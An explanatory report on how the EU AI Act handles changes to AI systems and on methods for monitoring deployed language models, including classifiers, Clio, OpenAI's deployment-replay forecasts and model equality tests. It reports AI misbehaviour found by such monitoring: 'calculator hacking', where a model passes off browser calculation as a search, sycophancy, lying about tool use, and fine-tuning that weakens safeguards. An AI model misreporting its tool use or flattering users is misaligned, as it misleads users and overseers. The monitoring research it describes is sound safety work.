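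In one of CERRE's easier hiring cases, the retailer's HR department starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification unless the vendor anticipated all of them.

CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify. For example, the retailer might use the unchanged tool for every job it advertises, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist with the vendor's own settings. It might also retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which can shift performance between demographic groups. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Whether that replacement reopens the assessment depends largely on what the vendor documented before launch. But a vendor cannot exempt every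 later change by predicting "future model updates", because planned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, bases the need for a new assessment on whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. It treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. A new assessment also need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. This saves a lot of work when a manufacturer changes the handle of a drill, but less when a vendor fine-tunes a language model, because fine-tuning for one task can alter answers on unrelated subjects, and the vendor has to test those subjects to find out whether it did.

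A planned change can also cause problems in another system that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates improve for elderly people. But the second vendor validated its alarms against the old estimates, so the alarms may now work less well. Neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification, even though the hospital's combined system has changed.

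### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it did not build if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. The company then takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

A deployer can change the purpose without any technical work, and so may do it without noticing. This could happen if a retailer's HR staff paste a few CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis, Hacker and Holweg argue that a company which does this for initial screening immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result. CERRE considers a milder case, in which staff rank the candidates themselves but use the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates'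 skills, and finds it unclear whether the company becomes a provider. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. In practice, summarising is hard to separate from screening, since a summary that leaves out a qualification can lead staff to reject a candidate.

Agents make the problem harder, because a system with tools and some freedom to plan may take up a high-risk task that no one assigned. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would extend the high-risk category to linked and agentic systems whose actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. That helps classify the system but does not settle who the provider is when neither the developer nor the customer chose the purpose.

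A new provider needs information that only the original provider has. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 specify that the original provider must supply, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A provider that fails to cooperate can now be fined. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

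Information need not flow the other way. CERRE found no apparent duty on a modifier to tell the original provider what it has changed.

### The monitoring plan and its uncertain start date

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep checking after sale that the systems meet the requirements. Providers must actively collect and analyse performance data from deployers and other sources throughout a system's life. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which could catch the problem with the hospital's alarms. The provider uses the findings in its risk management and may have to correct the system. If the correction is a substantial modification, the provider must assess the system again.

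The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III purpose and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The original Act had told the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must now instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

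The legislators dropped the binding template so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation. This makes sense for a law that covers both exam-marking software and systems that control power grids. But two providers of similar recruitment tools may then collect different data and count failures differently, leaving an authority unable to tell which tool is worse.

The text of the amendments in the Official Journal does not postpone Article 72 or Article 73, which deals with reporting serious incidents, though commentators disagree about this. It defers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph on guidelines. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

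In practice, though, the two articles seem to have almost nothing to apply to yet. They concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, which the amendments did defer. The requirements that monitoring is supposed to check are in Section 2. Article 111(2) separately exempts systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly. The guidance is due three months before the first group of high-risk rules takes effect, which suggests that the legislators expected monitoring to begin then. A court could still give more weight to their decision to leave both articles out of the list. A provider that starts monitoring early avoids the question and will have some data by December 2027.

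### The one-third test for general-purpose models

General-purpose models do not go through a conformity assessment. Their providers have other duties, such as documenting the model, and providers of the most capable models have additional safety duties. The Commission therefore had to decide when a downstream modifier, a company that changes someone else's model, becomes a provider itself.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company or person that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines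 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but they will guide enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

A common estimate of training computation is:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. For each token, training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustments. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

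Suppose the software firm fine-tunes this model on 200,000 old support chats of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. That takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one 50,000th of the threshold. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the firm would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did to reach the threshold, which would take ten billion such chats.

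Developers often keep their training figures secret. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these are one third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and one third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the lower threshold corresponds to about 79 billion tokens. This is lower than the threshold based on the original figure by a factor of 63, but the firm's fine-tuning would still be almost 800 times too small to reach it.

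The European Commission set the threshold high deliberately. Its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, and Williams and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office expected very few to qualify. Compute is a practical test because a firm can calculate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the dataset, and an authority can check it from the same two numbers. A test based on behaviour would require thousands of small firms to run safety evaluations just to find out whether the law applied to them.

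Compute is also a reasonable indicator of new capabilities, which usually take a lot of training to create. It is a poor indicator of lost safeguards, because a few thousand examples can be enough to weaken them. It does not reflect changes that involve no training, such as a new system prompt, a removed filter or a connection to a different database.

### Other ways to draw the line

Hacker and Holweg keep the compute threshold as it stood in the Commission's consultation draft and add a second test. Whatever the amount of compute, the modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong because of the change. They take the idea from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. If the scan reveals a major risk, the modifier would become a provider even if it used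 almost no compute.

In their examples, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would not. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning on news reports that name people might not, because the model could start accusing individuals of crimes. They would leave the case of a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals to the courts, even though it could get a worker killed. They argue that the fault there lies in how someone built the system, and that liability for negligence already gives the builder a reason to check the manuals.

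The scan catches dangers that a careful person could foresee from the data or the purpose. It would probably have flagged the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-4o, though perhaps not the wider misbehaviour that followed. It would probably also have passed the harmless instructions that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on them. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that small changes can have large effects, but they judge that requiring a full evaluation after every fine-tuning would burden small firms too much. A less burdensome option would be to send the same few hundred harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning. This would miss rare failures but reveal a general loss of safeguards.

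CERRE's proposals concern high-risk systems, where changes are judged by Article 3(23) rather than by compute. It wants the Commission's planned guidance to give engineers usable criteria, such as whether a change adds functions that bring new risks or significantly alters accuracy, bias or robustness. The guidance would sort changes by where they occur: in the model, in the surrounding system (including prompts and tools), in the safeguards, or in the organisation, such as a change in who oversees the system. It would also list typical changes that do and do not meet the test, as EU guidance on medical device software already does.

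To guard against gradual drift, CERRE also suggests that providers could periodically check whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. This seems worth the effort for language models, because a provider that compares each version only with the previous one may never see how far the model has moved from the version it assessed.

Williams and colleagues ask which companies should carry the duties. Regulators could put them on the companies that modify models, for example by making them test for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents. But these companies may know too little about the original model to test well. Regulators could instead require the original developers to build in safeguards and restrict certain modifications. These developers are far fewer and have more resources, but they might restrict harmless uses too, and they lose control of a model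 once they publish its weights. Regulators could also rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law, which is the least expensive option but may also be the least effective.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and, where regulation is introduced, duties on original developers. They would add targeted duties on modifiers if modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Under this approach, the company that hosts the fine-tuning service would bear most of the responsibility for the appliance assistant. It could automatically test every customer's fine-tuned model for weakened safeguards, but it would have no reason to test for bad advice about gas.

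### Agreeing on changes in advance

US medical device law has a more developed method for planned changes. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The table compares the US method with the EU exemption for planned changes.

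| Step | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the changes | A limited number of specific modifications | Changes to the system and its performance, set out in the technical documentation |
| Say how to make and test them | A protocol for data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and release | The technical measures that will keep the system compliant |
| Weigh the risks | An assessment of each change and of their combined effect | Part of the provider's general risk management |
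| Approve the plan | The FDA, as part of its review of the device | Usually the provider itself for Annex III systems, or a notified body where one is required |
| Make a planned change | No new application if the change follows the plan | No new conformity assessment |
| Make any other change | A new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or alters the intended use in a major way | A new assessment if the change is a substantial modification |

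The method suits software that finds tumours on scans. The manufacturer can plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, test it on a fixed set of scans with known diagnoses, and release the new version only if it finds enough of the tumours. The task stays the same, so the old and new scores can be compared.

The appliance assistant is a harder case. The software firm could plan for changes to its own prompt and for new product manuals. It could also let retailers set opening hours and tone, but not add instructions about gas or engineers' visits. That would turn most of the 200 sets of instructions into foreseen changes, and would have blocked the line about avoiding visits. For testing, the firm could keep a set of conversations in which customers report a gas smell in different words, with typos, or late in a long complaint. In each conversation, the assistant would have to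 tell the customer to leave the burner off under every new configuration.

The weak point is the underlying model, because the firm cannot specify changes that the model's developer, another company, will make for its own reasons. The firm could plan to accept any update that passes the tests, but that is much less specific than the FDA asks for. If an update fails and the developer retires the old version, the firm has to switch models or withdraw the assistant.

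If the pass mark for each monthly update is half a percentage point below the previous version's score, the score could fall from 95% to 89% in a year without a failed test. Comparing every version with the one originally assessed prevents this.

For a general-purpose chatbot, the plan would fail at the first step because nobody can list everything people will use it for. A new version that passes the tests may still be worse at something they don't cover. A plan could work for particular hazards, such as replies to people who mention suicide, if the developer agreed on tests and pass marks for each one. That would cover a small part of the product, though perhaps the part where failures do the most harm.

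### Too heavy, or too rigid

Providers mainly complain that the Act is too demanding. In the amending regulation, the European Union conceded that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. CERRE adds that a broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their systems, because they would fear another round of compliance work. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which its paper appeared, so the paper's emphasis on this concern is unsurprising. But the concern is reasonable, since a provider that hesitates to release an update may be delaying a safety fix.

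The burden is lighter than the complaint suggests for the typical Annex III system. The provider does its own assessment, can exempt changes from reassessment by planning for them, and need not retest parts that a change doesn't affect. Small firms may use simplified documentation. The uncertainty may be a greater burden than the tests, because a company that cannot tell whether swapping the underlying model requires a new assessment will either pay for one it does not need or skip one it does.

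The other complaint is that the Act treats a changing product as if it were fixed. An assessment describes the system as it was when it was tested, and a later change reopens the assessment only if it is big enough to matter. This gives providers a reason to call changes routine, and to avoid measurements that might show otherwise. It also gives deployers little protection against changes further up the supply chain, such as a developer's update that the provider never noticed.

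The transition rules give companies a more direct incentive to leave a product unchanged. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without a conformity assessment or a monitoring plan, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If it redesigns the tool in January 2028 to make it fairer, the high-risk rules apply in full.

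## Monitoring behaviour in use

A change can reopen an assessment only if somebody notices it. The AI Act leaves the choice of monitoring methods to providers, and these methods are still new. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues combined the results with a review of 87 papers. They found agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but few validated methods and no standard terminology.

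Monitoring can be divided into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, legal compliance and large-scale impacts. Most software firms already monitor operations, for example by tracking failed requests and slow replies. This would not reveal that an appliance assistant had given unsafe advice to relight a burner, because the reply would arrive promptly and the servers would be working normally.

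### Who can see what

Most methods for finding bad replies start from conversations, so their use depends on who has the conversation records. The table follows the supply chain that Stein and colleagues describe. An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a hosted model. Here, a company "sees" data if the data passes through its machines, even if contracts or privacy law forbid its staff to read it.

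| Arrangement | Model's developer | Company offering the product | Users and outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Conversations, feedback and the full configuration | The same company | Their own conversations, often without a version number |
| Product built on the developer's API | Requests and replies, including the system prompt, but not what the product does with the replies | Its own prompts, logs and complaints, but not the weights or unannounced changes to them | The product's replies, and the underlying model if they pay for API access |
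| Fine-tuned model on the developer's servers | The same as for an API product, plus the training examples and the altered weights | The same as for an API product, plus its own training examples | The product's replies, but usually not the fine-tuned model itself |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Nothing, unless the company reports it | Everything, including the exact weights | The product's replies, and an exact copy of the original model |

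Stein and colleagues point out that many companies run open-weight models on rented servers, so a large cloud provider still processes the data. If a company runs the model on its own hardware, no one else processes the data.

None of the four arrangements shows the developer what happened in the kitchen after the reply. Developers also publish little about how they would trace problems in other companies' products. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found explicit measures for this only at Microsoft, which gives its customers monitoring tools, and NVIDIA, which embeds watermarks in its models' outputs.

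### Classifiers on live traffic

Large providers run classifiers, models that sort text into categories, on users' messages and the replies as conversations happen. The classifier calculates a score for each kind of content the provider wants to catch, such as instructions for making a weapon. If a score passes a threshold, the software blocks the reply or flags the conversation.

Slower and more powerful classifiers then check the flagged conversations, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast classifiers miss. People review some of the alerts. The company ends up with blocked replies, a queue of cases and a count for each category. Six of the 11 developers in the survey explicitly describe monitoring outputs, and the other five are vague about it, though companies may do more than they publish.

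If a classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, a service with a million conversations a day will get 1,000 false alarms daily. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Companies can also be more selective about what they review. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating.

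Classifiers mostly catch problems that somebody has thought to look for. Advice on relighting a burner breaks no ordinary content policy, so the developer's classifiers would probably let it through. The software firm could train a classifier for gas, fire and electric shock, but only after thinking of those hazards. Agents are also difficult to monitor because a harmful task may consist of steps that each look harmless. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions and assess where they were leading.

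The best evidence on how much automatic monitoring misses comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The automatic monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

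The team offers two explanations. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, which detects a broken connection but not a call that succeeds and returns a fluent wrong answer.

The 38.3% covers incidents of all kinds, so it does not measure the share of harmful answers that monitors miss. Most of the severe incidents that the team studied in detail were slowdowns, errors or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved invalid output from a model. Users often reported invalid output, so the share detected by people may well be higher for bad answers than for incidents overall. The data also come from one company, end in early 2024, and leave out failures that neither a person nor a monitor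 noticed.

### Looking for problems nobody has listed

A company can also summarise its traffic and look for unexpected patterns. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation, instructed to omit anything that could identify the user. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. The language model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private details. Analysts can see the resulting topics without needing to open a conversation.

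Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy on about 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics. On real traffic, it revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged each one separately had nothing to flag. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, such as flagging harmless conversations about combat statistics in fantasy games as violent.

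Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, which sorts conversations by the work tasks they resemble, and for a 2025 study that classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional support, advice or companionship. Both measured what people use the model for, which is easier to judge from a summary than whether a reply did harm. The minimum group size also makes Clio poor at detecting rare failures. If 12 people in a month receive dangerous advice about gas, Clio may merge their conversations into a large group called "household repairs" or drop them because their group is too small.

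*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried using reasoning models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and to judge whether the assistant was to blame. The models then group the failures by theme. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in wording that could mean either some cells or entire rows. The assistant chose the rows without warning the user, who lost data as a result. The code did not look wrong, and the problem became visible only when the user came back to complain.

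This method relies on users staying in the conversation long enough to react. A customer who is pleased to have avoided an engineer's fee shows no decline in mood, and one who is hospitalised may never write again. Sycophancy is also hard to detect this way because people tend to enjoy it. Sheahan reports that the judging models caught some faults that users seemed not to notice, but these were still in conversations where the user's mood had declined.

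### Replaying past conversations through a new model

Developers can also use logs of the current model's conversations to predict how the next model will behave. OpenAI first described what it called production evaluations in December 2025 and published a larger study in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judging model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit searches for new ones. The team uses the share of replies with a given fault to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is out, they repeat the measurement on real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

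Because the sample is random, it avoids the illusory improvement that a firm sees when it replays only conversations that drew complaints. It also resembles real use much more closely than conventional tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests.

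The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before anyone looked at the actual rates, although the forecasts included a method change made after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

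OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. A forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 replies is off by that factor if the actual rate is 10. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. The difficult prompts have a different purpose, and OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, its safety documentation for the model, that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

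Replay did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It did better where changes were large, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to predict these categories, but they do not know in advance which ones they will be.

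The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

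Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release even though nobody had specified it as a target. However, this is only one example, and the fault is fairly common.

OpenAI says replay cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The sample excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who have opted out of data use, business accounts and all API traffic. A forecast for ChatGPT is therefore only indirect evidence about an appliance assistant built on the same model.

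The software firm could do its own replay, though, if the developer gives it access to the new version before withdrawing the old one. The firm's logs contain the 200 retailers' instructions in proportion to how much customers use each, which no test suite written in advance would match. Most of the logged conversations would be about deliveries and warranties, so the firm would also need to add some about gas.

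Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. A judging model then saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

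Outsiders can't access OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts of real-world misalignment based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The errors were far larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. For ordinary conversation, researchers can use it to compare models from different companies on the same realistic material.

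### Staged release

In a staged release, a provider first sends a new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users, perhaps 1%. It compares their complaints, flagged replies, ratings and abandoned conversations with everyone else's, then extends the release or reverses it. Because both groups use the product at the same time, a holiday or a news event affects them equally. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, so a firm that only compares this month with last month can easily mistake such variation for the effect of an update.

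A model's first users can be the developer's own staff. OpenAI paused the internal release of its model for long tasks after incidents during internal use, and turned the failures into tests. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use.

This kind of comparison can only protect users from harms that its measures detect. OpenAI ran one before releasing the GPT-4o update that it later had to roll back for sycophancy. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The software firm could make the same mistake, because a version that more often spares customers an engineer's visit will probably get better ratings. Like a drug trial, a small or short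 release can also miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

A firm that builds on someone else's model can stage a release only if the developer lets it choose between versions. It could then move five of the 200 retailers to the new model and keep the others on the old one for a month. If the developer replaces the model for everyone at once, the firm has no retailers still on the old model for comparison.

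### Fixed questions and tests from outside

A firm in that position can at least detect that something has changed by sending the same questions every night, with the same settings and the same judging model, and comparing the answers with earlier ones. For the appliance assistant, the questions could be the gas-smell conversations the firm would use to test planned changes, and the score would be the share of safe replies. This test costs little and needs no customer data, but it cannot detect hazards outside the question set, and the score will vary a little from night to night by chance.

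Statistical tests can detect a change without anyone judging the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many replies to the same prompts from two sources and ask whether both could come from the same model. They define the similarity of two replies as the number of positions at which the text matches, and calculate:

difference = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

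If A and B are the same model, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, so the result is close to zero. To judge whether the result is too far from zero, the researchers shuffle the labels A and B among the replies many times and recalculate it each time. If the real labels give a larger result than 95% of the shuffles, the sources probably differ.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested whether 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models gave replies with the same distribution as Meta's published weights. Eleven did not. This can happen when, for instance, a host stores the weights with less precision to save money. The test does not show whether the altered model is worse, and a harmless change in formatting can trigger it. A closed model has no published weights, so an outsider can only test today's replies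 against a stored earlier sample.

These tests need an interface that accepts many identical requests, and consumer apps rarely offer one. Gorijavolu and colleagues tried to test health chatbots as patients use them, but terms of service, request limits and bot-blocking software prevented large-scale testing, and unlabelled updates were a further obstacle. The team invented users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, but could not find out whether the chatbots used location, cookies, past conversations or subscription type. A difference between two users' answers could therefore have come from personalisation, a safety filter or chance.

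The choice of questions and the scoring also caused problems. Plain factual questions got stable answers, which hid the sycophancy that emerged in longer conversations. A check for factual errors will not catch a reply that is accurate but too reassuring. Models used as judges may also miss it if their training has biased them towards agreeable answers too.

The team wants developers to disclose which kinds of user data can affect health answers, to publish version numbers and useful changelogs, and to give researchers legal permission to test. Version numbers would probably be the easiest of these for developers to provide and the most helpful to outsiders, since without them nobody can repeat a study or tell whether a fault has gone. They would not show which user data affects the answers.

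### Monitoring by the organisations that use the system

Deployers have evidence that developers lack about what happens after a model produces an output. A hospital can check a summary against the patient's record and see whether a doctor corrected it. But a large hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and if it monitors each separately, it may find too few errors in any one task to see a pattern.

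Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals instead monitor models by capability, such as summarising, translating or answering clinical questions. In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, write notes from consultations and draft discharge instructions. Reviewers find information missing in all three, but too rarely in any one task to stand out. The hospital pools the errors and finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the inputs for all three tasks.

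The system collects samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with records of how staff use the outputs, such as how heavily doctors edit a draft. Automatic measures and judging models screen everything often and cheaply, and people check the flagged cases. The hospital gets a dashboard with one set of figures per capability. Kellogg and colleagues propose this system and illustrate it with an invented example, but they report no trial. They accept that the judging models also need checking, that the list of capabilities is incomplete, and that very risky uses still need separate monitoring.

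Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one place. Suppose the software firm pools all safety advice across its 200 retailers, each with the same number of conversations. If 199 of them have a failure rate of 0.1% and one has a rate of 10% because of its extra instruction, the pooled rate is about 0.15%, which looks like a minor fluctuation. To find the fault, the firm would have to break the figures down by both capability and retailer, which brings back the small samples that pooling was meant to avoid.

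Regulators are still finding out what deployers and manufacturers do in practice. On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency observed that manufacturers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked which measures companies use, how they divide the work between software and human experts, and what result triggers a closer investigation. It was especially interested in methods already in wide clinical use. The request was not guidance and set no requirements, and its questions suggest that the agency did not yet have a standard method in mind.

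### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies paste in confidential documents. Recording and searching these conversations to protect users also puts those users under surveillance. Employees can misuse the records, courts can demand them and criminals can steal them. Users who know their conversations are monitored may stop asking for help with the problems that most need monitoring.

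Removing names only partly protects privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised or aggregated data. A person who describes a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job is easy to recognise without a name.

An automatic check arguably adds little intrusion if no person reads the text, because the host's computers process every conversation anyway. This argument is persuasive for a classifier that blocks a reply and keeps no record. It is weaker for flagged conversations, because someone eventually has to read some of them to check whether the classifier was right. Summaries such as Clio's let people go longer without reading the text, but they leave out small groups of conversations.

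Consent is a stronger justification, and Stein and colleagues suggest that users could donate their conversations for monitoring. WildChat collects conversations this way, and OpenAI restricts its replay studies to users whose settings allow it. But the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Someone who turns on a temporary chat to ask about an overdose is missing from the sample, and collecting more conversations from people who consent will not correct for that.

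The software firm could also keep its logs, check them itself for dangerous advice, and send the developer only the number of cases for each version of the model. Kellogg and colleagues similarly want hospitals to pool their findings through standardised records of AI use, without sharing patient data. Stein and colleagues propose collecting statistics for governments, such as the volume of use in each industry.

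The developer could tell from counts that something went wrong after an update, but not why. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their principles for monitoring, since a company that stores less can reconstruct less later. A workable compromise for the appliance assistant would be to delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks, keep those that mention gas, fire or injury for longer, and agree in the contracts who may read them after a suspected accident.

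## Turning observations into failure rates

A failure rate is the number of bad replies divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Suppose the appliance assistant gave 12 dangerous replies in March and 24 in June. If it handled one million conversations in March and four million in June, the rate fell from 12 to 6 per million even though the count doubled.

The right unit of exposure depends on the hazard. Most of the assistant's conversations are about deliveries and warranties, so dividing the number of cases of dangerous gas advice by all conversations would make the product look safer whenever delivery problems led to more conversations. Dividing by conversations that mention gas avoids this, provided the firm can find them.

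The firm also has to split exposure by configuration, because the overall failure rate can change even when no configuration has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one configuration fails once in 10,000 conversations and another fails ten times in 10,000. If the worse one grows from 10% to 50% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.9 to 5.5 per 10,000. To trace that rise to the change in traffic, the firm needs a version label on every conversation, including those that went well. If it labels only the complaints, it can't calculate a failure rate for each configuration, because it doesn't know how many conversations each one handled.

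### When testing finds no failures

As in the RotaShield calculation, the chance of *n* interactions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure, which is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three.

If a firm runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million daily interactions could still have up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the firm would need 30 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

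The bound holds only for the kind of use the firm sampled. Testing 10,000 single questions in English reveals little about long conversations in Polish, and 10,000 rewordings of the same 100 questions provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent tests. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure, and the bound doubles if the judge misses half of them.

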